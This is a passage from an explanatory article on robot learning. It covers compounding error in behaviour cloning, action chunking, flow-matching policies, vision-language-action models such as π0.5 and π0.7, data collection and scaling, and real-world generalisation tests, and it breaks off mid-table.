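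The calculation also assumes that a policy can match the expert exactly. A chess program either plays the expert's move or doesn't, but an arm that moves to 30.01° when the expert moved to 30° would count as disagreeing, so for robots, error has to be measured as a distance. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert moves smoothly and the system settles by itself after a disturbance. An error that grew by 5% at each step would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

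The proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert, that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations. The commands that keep one system steady make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the expert. The policy must react to its own drift without information about which system it is in, and in one of them its reactions make the drift worse.

In a simulation of such a system, plain cloning did worst of the learned policies, a diffusion policy (described below) did better, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Random commands, or no commands at all, eventually did better than every learned policy, because the errors they produced stopped growing.

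The exponential result is a worst case, and it applies only to smooth policies that choose one action at a time from the current situation, with either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. It also does not apply when the demonstrations vary enough. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system does not settle by itself, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error.

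Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that predicting actions in chunks is one way to keep a policy's errors from compounding. The chunks need not be very long, but the robot must carry out each one without querying the policy again, which breaks the feedback between the policy and its own drift. If the system settles by itself, the drift shrinks during the chunk, and the total error stays within a constant multiple of the training error however long the job is. Predicting many steps but carrying out only one before predicting again does not limit the error in this way.

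Robot arms often meet the condition because they still use the joint feedback of classical control. If a policy outputs target positions, the motors pull the arm towards them and small disturbances die out. For systems that do not settle, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved that jolting the expert's movements in some of the demonstrations, while recording the action the expert intended, can replace DAgger's repeated rounds. Zhao and colleagues thought this technique too risky for fine work, so the practical obstacle remains.

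| Work | What the policy learns from | Main conditions | Growth of the error with $T$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, plain cloning | ordinary demonstrations | a known error rate in the expert's situations | up to $T^2$ |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | expert's answers for the robot's own situations | the expert can recover quickly from a mistake | $T$ |
| Foster and colleagues | ordinary demonstrations | exact matching is possible, the candidates include the expert, one policy for all steps, fixed total reward | none |
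| Simchowitz and colleagues | ordinary demonstrations | continuous movements, a smooth policy that chooses one at a time | exponential in the worst case |
| Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues | ordinary demonstrations | continuous movements in chunks, a system that settles by itself | none beyond a constant factor |

### Action chunks in practice

Roboticists had adopted chunks two years before this proof, when Zhao and colleagues introduced them to teach a pair of cheap arms fine two-handed tasks. Their system, ALOHA, cost less than $20,000. A person moves two small arms by hand, and two larger arms copy their joint angles. The larger arms are accurate only to 5–8 mm, so the policy has to correct their errors using images from four webcams.

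The policy, called ACT, takes the camera images and joint angles and predicts the next $k$ sets of target angles, 14 numbers each. It learns to predict the angles of the small arms the person held, because the gap between those and the large arms' actual angles determines how hard the large arms push. The large arms follow 50 targets a second, so a ten-second job has 500 steps, but with $k=100$ the policy predicts only five times.

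Chunks also help with pauses. When a person hesitates during a demonstration, the image stays the same and the recorded action is to stay still. A policy that predicts one step at a time can learn to stop there and never start again. A chunk can include both the pause and the movement that follows it.

In simulation, the success rate averaged 1% when the policy predicted a single step and 44% with chunks of 100. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 or 400, because the robot was acting for four to eight seconds without new observations. Even two seconds is a long time if a mug is slipping, so in normal use ACT makes a new prediction at every step and averages all its predictions for that step, giving older ones more weight. Zhao and colleagues found that this helped, though it differs from the uninterrupted execution assumed in the 2025 proof.

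Large models take longer to compute a chunk of actions, so the robot has to start computing the next chunk before the current one runs out, and the two must join smoothly. Physical Intelligence published a method for this in June 2025.

### Starting from noise

Training on squared error has another weakness. Suppose a robot hand has to pass a bottle on its way to a mug. In half of the demonstrations the person goes 10 cm to the left, and in the other half 10 cm to the right. A policy that always outputs $c$ has an average squared error of

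$$\tfrac12(c-10)^2+\tfrac12(c+10)^2 = c^2+100,$$

which is smallest at $c=0$. The hand goes straight into the bottle, the one path that nobody demonstrated.

Diffusion and flow-matching policies avoid this by starting from random numbers and refining them into a movement in several steps. Different random numbers can produce different movements. Image generators work the same way.

Flow matching is the simpler of the two. Let $A$ be a demonstrated chunk, $o$ what the robot sensed at its start, and $z$ a set of random numbers of the same size as $A$. For a value of $s$ between 0 and 1, the training program mixes the two:

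$$A^{s} = (1-s)\,z + s\,A .$$

At $s=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $s=1$ it is the demonstration. The direction from the noise to the demonstration is $A-z$. The network $v_\theta$ sees only the mixture, the robot's observation and $s$, and training teaches it to predict this direction:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,v_\theta(A^{s},o,s) - (A-z)\,\big\|^2 .$$

To produce a movement, the robot draws fresh noise as $A^0$ and takes small steps in the predicted direction until $s$ reaches 1:

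$$A^{s+\delta} = A^{s} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{s},o,s).$$

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a general robot policy from Physical Intelligence, produces each chunk of 50 actions in ten steps ($\delta = 0.1$). The large image-and-language part of the network runs once per chunk, and only a smaller part runs at every step. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a model with 552 billion adjustable values, uses the same loss with four steps.

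The loss is still a squared error, so the network still averages, but only over the demonstrations that could have produced the mixture it is given. These become fewer as the noise fades. In the bottle example, call left −1 and right +1, and suppose the starting noise is +0.5. At first both sides are equally likely, so an ideal network moves the value towards the middle, and after four of the ten steps it is 0.35. By then a positive value makes right likely enough that the value starts to rise, and it reaches +1 at the tenth step. A start at −0.5 ends at −1.

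Diffusion policies came first. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to estimate the noise added to a chunk of demonstrated actions. To generate a new chunk, the robot started with random noise and repeatedly subtracted part of the network's estimate, usually adding some fresh noise each time. Training used 100 noise levels, but ten denoising steps were enough on a real robot and took 0.1 seconds on a gaming graphics card. The robot then carried out part of the chunk, typically eight actions, before planning again.

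### What the robots of 2023 learned

The table gives the number of demonstrations and the success rate for each real-world task. ACT had 25 attempts at each, and most of the Diffusion Policy tasks had 20.

| Method | Task | Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Put a battery into a remote control | 50 | 96% |
| ACT | Put a shoe on a model foot and fasten it | 50 | 92% |
| ACT | Open a zip bag | 50 | 88% |
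| ACT | Open the lid of a small sauce cup | 50 | 84% |
| ACT | Cut a piece of tape and hang it on a box | 50 | 64% |
| ACT | Thread a cable tie through its loop | 100 | 20% |
| Diffusion Policy | Spread sauce on pizza dough | 90 | 100% |
| Diffusion Policy | Push a T-shaped block into place | 136 | 95% |
| Diffusion Policy | Turn a mug upside down with its handle to the left | 250 | 90% |
| Diffusion Policy | Pour sauce on pizza dough | 90 | 79% |
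| Diffusion Policy | Unroll a mat | 162 | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy | Fold a T-shirt | 284 | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy | Use a hand-cranked egg beater | 210 | 55% |

Fifty ACT demonstrations amounted to about ten minutes of recording, but collecting them took half an hour or more, including resets and failed attempts. Training took five hours on one graphics card. These were large advances. Four earlier methods never completed the battery or zip-bag task. But the tests used the same objects, place and robot as training, and in the ACT tests the starting positions varied only along a 15 cm line. The table therefore gives little evidence of how the robots would perform in another kitchen.

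The number of demonstrations is also a poor guide to the result. Spreading sauce reached a perfect score with 90 demonstrations, while folding a shirt reached only 75% with 284. In the cable-tie task, the arms picked up the tie in 92% of attempts, caught its tail in 40% and threaded it in 20%. The tie was black on a black table, and its loop was 3 mm wide. When the mat-unrolling robot missed its first grasp, it often repeated the same failed movement, which is consistent with the argument about unknown territory.

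The demonstrator's equipment also mattered. An expert demonstrating how to use an egg beater failed all ten attempts with controls that didn't let them feel the forces on the robot's arms, and succeeded in all ten with controls that did.

### Does representing several ways to act explain the success?

The left-or-right argument is the usual explanation for why these policies work, and its mathematics is right, but recent experiments give it little support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, which works equally well clockwise and anticlockwise. Every batch of training data contained both directions equally. Yet in all ten training runs, the policy came to turn the block mostly in one direction, on average in 97.6% of attempts, and that direction varied from run to run.

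The problem came from the trained networks, not the method. An ideal noise remover, computed directly from the demonstrations, produced both directions about equally. The trained networks had not learned when the two paths separate, which in the bottle example is at the reversal after the fourth step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues largely fixed this by pairing each demonstration with nearby noise during training instead of random noise. The less common behavior then appeared 6 to 15 times as often in three simulated tasks.

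Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested the explanation more directly. They trained the same networks once with flow matching and once with plain squared error, and compared them on 28 standard benchmarks. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful, mostly tasks that need high precision. Earlier studies had usually given the squared-error policies weaker networks.

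They also generated 64 movements for the same situation and had the robot carry out the average. If the policy had been choosing between left and right, the average would have failed badly, but success fell only from 97% to 95% on pushing the T-shaped block and from 80% to 76% on hanging a tool on a frame. ACT's success is further evidence, since in use it turns off its only source of variety and always produces the same output for the same input.

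Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to computing the movement in several steps, with training at each step and some added noise. A two-step policy that does not try to represent several ways to act performed nearly as well as flow matching. This fits Simchowitz and colleagues' finding that diffusion can help even when the expert always acts the same way. In practice, the type of network and the use of chunks seem to matter more than the loss.

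A robot that has learned only one way past the bottle can still do the task, but if someone puts a box on that side, the lost route would be useful.

### How many demonstrations a new task needs

For one job with familiar objects in one place, 50 to a few hundred demonstrations is still a reasonable estimate. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues used 50 to 100 in 2025 for the simulated tool-hanging task. Harder jobs take more. Physical Intelligence needed up to nine hours of new data for most of its household challenges, which would be at most 540 demonstrations if each lasted a minute.

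Some models need far fewer demonstrations because they have already trained on many other tasks. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, mention that RDT-1B, a 2024 model, has learned skills from one to five demonstrations. It had first trained on more than a million recordings from other robots and tasks, so those demonstrations were a small part of its training data.

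They ran their own comparison of four policies on the same two-armed robot. ACT, which learned each task from scratch in a few hours of computing, was the most consistent when the test conditions matched the training. π0 coped best when the objects moved or changed. The policies still accumulated errors over long tasks, released objects too early and narrowly missed grasps. For long tasks with cloth and other soft objects, Zhang, Qi and Zheng found that performance levelled off as they added demonstrations.

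Copying also limits a policy to roughly the level of its teacher. Tedrake gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which became a strong player by imitating human games but needed to play against itself to reach championship level. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence added practice by the robots themselves to the training of π\*0.6.

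## One model for many tasks and robots

A policy that has learned one job from fifty recordings can do that job and little else. A household would need hundreds of such policies, each with its own recorded demonstrations. Since 2022 several groups have instead trained single networks on many jobs, often with data from many types of robot. The usual design is the *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction for the job and outputs robot movements.

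### From an instruction to a movement

Physical Intelligence's π models turn an instruction, such as "put the blue mug on the rack," into motions for a two-armed robot. Other groups have partly copied the models' design.

Most of the network is a *vision-language model*, which has already been trained on images and text from the web, for example by captioning photographs and answering questions about them. It divides each camera image into small patches and the sentence into pieces of words, and turns every patch and piece into a list of numbers. Dozens of layers then update each list using the others, so that the numbers for "blue mug" depend on the patches that show one. The web has plenty of pictures of mugs, so the network doesn't have to learn what a mug looks like from the robot recordings.

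A smaller network, the *action expert*, reads these lists along with the robot's joint angles and produces a chunk of movements by flow matching, in five or ten refinement steps. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes the company's April 2026 model, which has about 4 billion adjustable values in the vision-language part and 860 million in the action expert. The model receives up to four camera views, each with up to six frames of history taken one second apart, so that the robot can keep track of what it has already done.

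Each chunk covers 50 steps, or one second at the usual 50 commands a second. The robot carries out only 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a newer chunk, so it responds to new images two or three times a second. Because the robot keeps moving while it computes, training included simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds. If the mug slips just after a chunk begins, half a second or more can pass before the movement changes.

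Figure's *Helix* shortens the robot's reaction time by splitting the work between a slow network and a fast one. The slow network, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, processes the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and condenses both into one list of numbers. The fast network, with 80 million parameters, reads the latest list together with fresh camera images and sends commands to the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Each network runs on its own chip inside the robot. The list is always slightly out of date, so the engineers trained the fast network on lists with the same lag.

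Figure trained Helix with a plain regression loss instead of flow matching, which fits the evidence that the choice between them matters less than roboticists thought. Figure reports that its robots picked up thousands of household objects new to them, but gives no success rate.

One network can control different robots only if their commands share a format. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes LingBot-VLA 2.0, which the Chinese company Robbyant trained on data from 20 robot types. Every command is a list of 55 numbers: 14 for arm joints, 14 for the poses of the two hands, 2 for grippers, 12 for finger joints, 4 for the waist, 2 for the head and 3 for driving, while 4 are spare. A robot with one arm and no wheels leaves most of the list empty. The action module contains 32 small subnetworks and uses four of them for each element of a chunk, so that they can specialise.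 *RoboSeed* (2026), which reproduced the model, notes that using only four does not reduce the computation needed to process camera images and language.

### Google's RT models and the first pooled dataset

Google built the early models of this kind. It trained RT-1 (2022) on 130,000 demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months, mostly in office kitchens. RT-1 could follow more than 700 instructions and succeeded in 97% of attempts at instructions it had been trained on.

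RT-2 (2023) adapted a vision-language model to output each movement as a string of numbers, generated in the same way as words. It succeeded about 62% of the time on objects, backgrounds and places that were new to the robot, compared with 32% for RT-1. Its largest version could output only one to three commands a second. Later models have largely solved this problem by predicting actions in chunks and using a separate action expert to generate them.

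Later in 2023, Google and more than 20 research institutions pooled over a million recordings from 22 types of robot into the Open X-Embodiment collection. At several of the labs, a policy trained on the mixture succeeded about 50% more often than the lab's own method. The collection was the standard training set for years. *CogACT* (2024), for example, used 25 of its datasets, which contain 0.4 million recordings. The largest collections now hold more than 100,000 hours of recordings and are owned by companies.

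### Predicting the video first

A *world-action model* starts from a network that generates video instead of one that answers questions about pictures. The network has learned how scenes change from a huge number of clips, including how a mug rises when fingers lift it. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company, outlines how the approach developed. Early systems generated images of the job in progress, then worked out the movements that would take the robot from one image to the next. Newer ones often generate the future images and the movements together.

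Working out a movement from "before" and "after" images is much easier than deciding what to do from the "before" image alone. Ai and colleagues found that their model learned significantly faster when it also received a picture of the goal. The hard part is then generating a video that is physically accurate. A generated clip can look convincing even if the gripper passes through a mug's handle, and an arm that follows it will miss. Generating images also takes computing time that the robot needs for reacting.

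Test results are mixed. In the simulated kitchens of the RoboCasa benchmark, the video-based model Cosmos Policy completed 67.1% of attempts and π0.5 62.1%. On RoboDojo, a harder simulated test, the video-based X-WAM completed 3.8% and π0.5 6.9%. Xiaomi published these comparisons, and its own vision-language-action model came first on both, at 74.5% and 13.9%.

Some groups use only part of the idea. LingBot-VLA 2.0 predicts features and depths of future images as a training exercise meant to teach it the consequences of movements.

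### What π0.5 gained from other people's kitchens

Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025 as a model for cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had never trained. The company had only about 400 hours of recordings from the wheeled two-armed robots it wanted to use. Black, Brown and colleagues report in *π0.5* that 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, including fixed arms in many homes, various robots in laboratories, and web images with captions and questions. In a later phase, the model also learned from recordings of a person talking a robot through a job.

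The model works in two stages. If $o$ is what the robot senses, $\ell$ the request ("clean the kitchen"), $\hat\ell$ a smaller step ("pick up the plate") and $a$ the chunk of movements, then

$$\pi(a,\hat\ell \mid o,\ell) = \pi(a \mid o,\hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o,\ell).$$

The network first generates a description of the step in words, then produces movements for that step alone. Each source of training data can therefore help with the stage it suits. Captions and spoken coaching contain no movements, but they help the network learn which step comes next. Data from a fixed laboratory arm helps it learn to grip a plate, even if that arm has never cleaned a kitchen.

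Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) tested this by training versions of the model with one source left out.

| Training data | Cleaning tasks, success | Putting new kinds of object in a drawer, success | Same drawer test, instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web images and text | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| No data from laboratory robots | 67% | 49% | 67% |
| No data from fixed arms in many homes | 57% | 31% | 33% |

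Web data made no difference to the cleaning tasks but a large difference when the objects were new, since the model could have learned their names from the web. Without training data from fixed arms in many homes, the robot attempted what the instruction asked in only 33% of drawer tests and succeeded in 31%, so nearly all of its failures were wrong choices rather than fumbled grasps.

Success here means the share of steps completed, such as objects put in the right place, so the robot did not necessarily finish 83% of rooms. Each smaller version also had less data in total, so the test can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A further experiment points to variety, because performance rose with the number of places in the training data, and with about 100 of them the model did roughly as well as one trained in the test places.

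### What π0.7 added to the prompt

Larger mixtures of training data can combine good and bad attempts at the same task. Recordings of a person folding a shirt neatly, a beginner doing it slowly and an earlier robot dropping it all carry the label "fold the shirt", and a network trained on all three will learn a behaviour somewhere in between. The usual remedy is to discard the bad recordings, but Physical Intelligence kept them and labelled them by quality.

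A π0.7 prompt can name the task (peel vegetables), the current step (pick up the peeler), the length of the recording (8,000 steps, or 160 seconds), its quality on a scale from one to five, whether the robot is making a mistake at that moment, and whether the commands are joint angles or hand positions. People scored the quality and marked the mistakes. When the robot is in use, the prompt always specifies a quality of five and no mistake, and the length is set to the 15th percentile of recording lengths for that task.

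The robot can also exaggerate the effect of these labels. At each refinement step, the network computes a direction twice, once with the labels ($v_{\text{labels}}$) and once without ($v_{\text{none}}$). In simplified notation, the robot then follows

$$v = v_{\text{labels}} + \beta\,(v_{\text{labels}} - v_{\text{none}}),$$

with $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2 for difficult jobs. This pushes the movement further from the average of all recordings and towards the good ones. Image generators use the same trick to follow a description more closely.

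The prompt can also include images of the goal. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify where the gripper should hold the handle, but an image of the gripper on the handle can show this. A separate image-editing network with 14 billion parameters draws the scene as it should look at the end of the current step, and redraws it at least every four seconds. Only a quarter of the training examples included goal images. The team also left out other parts of the prompt at random, so the robot can work from whatever parts it has.

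Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) is a single model that matched the success rates of specialist models, each trained by reinforcement learning on one job, such as making espresso. It also folded laundry and built boxes faster than the specialists did, though it had the advantage of training on recordings of them at work. One version trained without recordings from earlier robot tests and another trained without the quality labels both did worse on every job, losing more speed than accuracy. The labels thus let the model learn from robots' failures, which occur in ordinary use. π0.7 could also fold laundry on a type of robot for which it had no laundry recordings.

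### Four ways to collect data

Each teleoperation recording takes up a robot and a trained person. Ken Goldberg told UC Berkeley News that eight hours of work gives eight hours of data (the interview also ran in The Robot Report as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025). Three kinds of data are easier to collect, but each lacks something that teleoperation provides.

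| Source | Cost | What it records well | Main weakness | A large example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | highest: a robot and an operator for every hour | the robot's own images, joint angles and commands | slow, and often repeats a few tasks in a few places | LingBot-VLA 2.0: 50,000 hours |
| Handheld grippers | no robot needed | the path of the gripper and the view from it | no robot arm, so a movement may be awkward or impossible for one | Xiaomi: over 100,000 hours |
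| Simulation | low per hour once someone has built the scene | every position and force in the simulator | the simulated contact differs from real contact | 1,000 simulated demonstrations made from 10 real ones, in an Nvidia study |
| Video of people | lowest: a camera on the head | varied tasks and places | finger positions are estimates, and forces are missing | Nvidia's EgoScale: 20,854 hours |

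A handheld gripper is a pair of robot fingers on a handle, with a camera attached. A person does ordinary jobs with it in a shop or a kitchen, and software reconstructs the gripper's path. Xiaomi trained a network on 100,000 hours of these recordings, which an AI model labelled in about two weeks by describing how the scene changed in each short clip. Xiaomi then trained the network on a further 10,000 hours, most of them from real robots, so that it could use robot arms and follow requests instead of descriptions.

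Much of the raw data is unusable. Wu, Wang and colleagues began with about 90,000 hours from robots and kept 50,000. Their software discarded jerky recordings and ones in which the robot stood still more than 95% of the time. People then laid a computer drawing of the robot over the video to check whether the recorded joint angles matched. The team also kept half of about 20,000 hours of human video.

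Simulation works for walking but is much weaker for handling objects. Robbyant's first LingBot-VLA succeeded in 86.7% of attempts in a simulated two-armed test with varied scenes, and 16.9% in a test of 100 jobs on real robots. The two tests used different jobs, and the simulated one supplied about four times as many demonstrations per job, so only part of the gap is due to the simulator. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) attributes simulation's weakness at handling to friction and tiny deformations that nobody can measure well. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

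### What more data buys

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, trained the first LingBot-VLA on increasing amounts of teleoperated data, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Its success rate on 25 real jobs rose with more data and showed no sign of levelling off. Success rates were still low in the full test of 100 jobs, where each model first trained on 130 demonstrations of each job and had three minutes per attempt. LingBot-VLA averaged 16.9%, ahead of π0.5 at 13.0% and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 at 7.3%. On one of the robots, it failed every attempt at many of the jobs.

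Xiaomi's experiment is the most informative because it tested the robot in new places and with new objects, though the four jobs were familiar (storing shoes, packing a bag, and tidying a table and a sofa). Without handheld-gripper data, the model succeeded in 26% of attempts. Success rose to 53% with 2,500 hours of this data, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. For storing shoes, it rose from 0% to 75%.

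Failures fell from 47% to 31% to 25%, so each doubling of the data cut them by about a fifth. Three measurements are too few to extrapolate far, and a small change in any of them would change the result a lot. But if the pattern held, cutting failures to 10% would take about 400,000 hours of data, and cutting them to 1% would take about 800 million hours, or some 90,000 years. This calculation shows why companies also use practice and extra demonstrations of the particular job. With an average of under ten hours of data per job, Xiaomi's model reached 75% success on four new jobs, and π0.5 reached 40%.

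Bigger networks help too, but less reliably. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 61% of attempts with 2.6 billion parameters, 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. *ScaleVLA* tested networks with up to 552 billion parameters and found the largest benefits where robot data was scarce, conditions had changed or contact had to be precise. On a real robot, the 552-billion version inserted a charger more reliably than a 2-billion version, but needed more computing hardware.

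Precision makes the need for data much worse. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured this on three tasks, including putting a peg into a hole. If $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $P$ the allowed error and $c$ a constant for the task, then the data needed for a given success rate follows

$$\log N = \alpha + \frac{\beta}{P-c},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are also constants. For a made-up task with $c=0$, suppose 100 demonstrations are enough at a tolerance of 4 mm and 1,000 at 2 mm. The formula then gives 100,000 at 1 mm. No amount of data reaches a tolerance of $c$. Collecting more of the same recordings is therefore a poor way to teach a robot to insert plugs, and better sensors or a better controller may be cheaper.

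### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg, who also co-founded the warehouse robot company Ambi Robotics, made the best-known case that robots lack data. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Reading 250 words a minute day and night for that long comes to about 13 trillion words. The largest robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he concluded, collecting as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

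Goldberg doubts that simulation or video can fill the gap soon. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but no one can yet reliably recover exact finger movements from flat images, and he does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. He proposes putting robots into commercial use first, by combining learned networks with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning separate modules for geometry, motion planning and control that engineers can test and repair one at a time. The robots collect data as they work, and people step in when they fail. Ambi's package sorters have gathered 22 years of recordings in four years this way, and Goldberg says Waymo's driverless cars improve by the same method.

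Part of this argument is already out of date. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of data are about 11 years, so the ratio has fallen from 100,000 to one to roughly 9,000 to one. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI alone collected more than 100,000 hours in a year. The comparison also assumes a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Goldberg suspects it needs more. The π0.5 experiment suggests that variety can replace some of the volume, since 100 places were enough for simple household jobs. Ambi's 22 years of data are twice Xiaomi's total but come from sorting and stacking parcels.

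The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates how long robots would take to collect as much data as the language model Llama 2 was trained on, which was 2 trillion pieces of text. One robot producing ten useful pieces of data a second would need over 6,000 years of continuous work, which the post raises to 70,000 to allow for downtime and wasted recordings. A fleet of 1,000 robots would cut that to 70 years. Adding ten years of simulation for every robot year would cut the time by another factor of ten, and adding ten years of human video would do the same, bringing it to 0.7 years. The post puts the cost at around a billion dollars.

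The last two steps are too optimistic. One robot year, ten simulated years and ten years of video add up to 21 years of data, not 100, so the answer should be about 3.3 years. This assumes that an hour of video is worth as much as an hour on a robot, which the post lists as a doubt.

The best evidence on that doubt comes from Nvidia's *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which used 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, covering 6,015 tasks. Software estimated the camera's motion and the positions of 21 points on each hand, and converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand. A network learned to predict these movements. Its prediction error fell by nearly the same amount with each doubling of the data from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and the robot completed more of its real tasks at each stage.

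Zheng and colleagues next trained the network on recordings of people (50 hours) and robots (4 hours) doing matching jobs in front of matching cameras, and finally on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task. Average success on tasks such as sorting cards and using a syringe was 54% higher than without the human video and matching recordings. Even noisy estimates of finger positions were useful, contrary to what Goldberg expected. But unlike YouTube video, the human video included 829 hours recorded with accurate hand tracking, and the robot still needed demonstrations of its own.

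Other groups have found the same trend. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) held the robot data fixed while increasing human video from zero to 7,831 hours, and success on four real tasks rose at every step. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, however, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) found that human recordings helped only after the model had trained on enough varied robot data. Physical Intelligence, where most of that team works, explains that varied robot training leads the network to represent human hands and robot grippers in similar ways. Human video therefore supplements robot data but does not yet replace it. Figure's robots learned to walk through cluttered homes from human video alone, but that task involves no grasping.

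*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) summarises a formal debate among roboticists at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the two sides. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued that physical models fail outside controlled settings, and Tedrake reported that as the number of demonstrations grew, his robots began to recover from mistakes without being programmed to. Leslie Kaelbling replied that without models, engineers risk building systems that "work, until they suddenly don't". Tedrake expects that robots will need both data and models.

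### Language models that plan or write the program

A robot can also take on a new task without any recordings of it. A general language model, like those behind chatbots, reads the request and either lists the steps or writes a program, and existing software moves the robot. For the blue mug, the program might call a detector to find the mug, call a grasp planner, close the gripper, check the gap between the fingers to confirm that they are holding something, and then move to the rack. Google showed both versions in 2022. SayCan chose steps from a list of trained skills, and Code as Policies wrote Python programs.

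This approach suits Goldberg's kind of engineering because a person can read the program and see which line failed. It also needs little or no robot data. On tabletop tasks, TiPToP, which combines a learned grasp network with a planner, matched or beat a version of π0.5 trained on 350 hours of demonstrations with the same type of arm.

*CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 AI models on writing programs for robot arms. The models did well with convenient commands that engineers had prepared, but worse when they had to build the same behaviour from basic ones. Letting them see the result and rewrite their code made up much of the difference.

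Language models also speed up human programmers. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of employees without robotics experience tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude, the company's AI, finished seven of eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

A program of this kind does not cope well with a towel that bunches up or a plug that catches on the edge of its socket, because nobody has a reliable ready-made command for either. Many recent systems therefore use a language model to plan and a learned policy to control the robot's movements. In Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025), one model can look up local recycling rules on the web, decide which bin each item belongs in, and pass the steps in words to a vision-language-action model.

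π0.7 can acquire its planner from conversation. A person talks the robot through an unfamiliar job several times, one step after another, and the company then trains a second network to issue those instructions by itself. The robot learns the order of the steps without any new teleoperation, provided that it can already carry out each one.

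## Performance in unfamiliar places and on new tasks

A household robot will encounter kitchens, mugs and requests that were not in its training. Roboticists call success under such conditions *generalisation*. They call a test *zero-shot* if the robot had no training on the test conditions, but neither term specifies which conditions were new.

A test can differ from a robot's training in four ways. The place can be new, as when a robot that learned to clear one sink faces another. The object can be new, such as a mug of a shape the robot has never gripped. The task can be new, as when a robot that has stacked mugs must hang one on a hook for the first time. The policy can also be controlling a robot it was not trained on, with longer arms or a different hand. The table sorts the main real-world tests by which of these is new.

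| Test | New | Familiar from training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt, grasping (2018) | objects | place, task, robot | 96% of grasps |
| π0.5, cleaning homes | place | task, robot | 83% of steps |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, four jobs | place, objects | task, robot | 75% of attempts |
| Helix 2.5, three chores | place, objects | task, robot | 56% of whole chores |
| π0.7, folding shirts on industrial arms | the pairing of task and robot | the task on another robot, the robot on other tasks | 80% of shirts |
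| π0.7, jobs for which nobody collected data | task | robot | mostly 60–80% |

These scores cannot be used to rank the systems, because the tests count success differently. A robot that completes each step of a four-step chore 83% of the time, independently of the others, finishes the whole chore only 47% of the time (0.83⁴). If π0.5 and Helix 2.5 were measured the same way, their scores might be close or in the opposite order.

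### Thirty rented homes

Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, announced the Helix 2.5 results on 17 September 2026. Adcock (2026) wrote on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were working there "without any new training". The robots had no new training for the homes, but they did have new training for the chores.

Figure first trained a network on Index, its collection of recorded human behaviour. It then made one policy for each of three chores by training that network further on examples of the chore from other places. Each policy stayed the same in all 30 homes, according to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's write-up. Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding in advance, and an AI model and then people checked that none of these items appeared in the chore training data.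 The sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged to the homes.

The chores may also have appeared in Index. 爱范儿 reports that none of them made up more than 1.90% of it, but 1.9% of 100,000 hours would still be 1,900 hours of practice on a single chore.

Before each attempt, people scattered the toys, crumpled the towels or messed up the bed, with no fixed starting positions for the objects. Figure gave no credit for a partly finished chore. An attempt also failed if the robot ran out of time or a person had to step in for safety. The control policies in the last column had the same design, chore data and tests, but were not trained on Index.

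| Chore | Complete when | Time limit | Successes with Index | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | all 13 to 15 toys are in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
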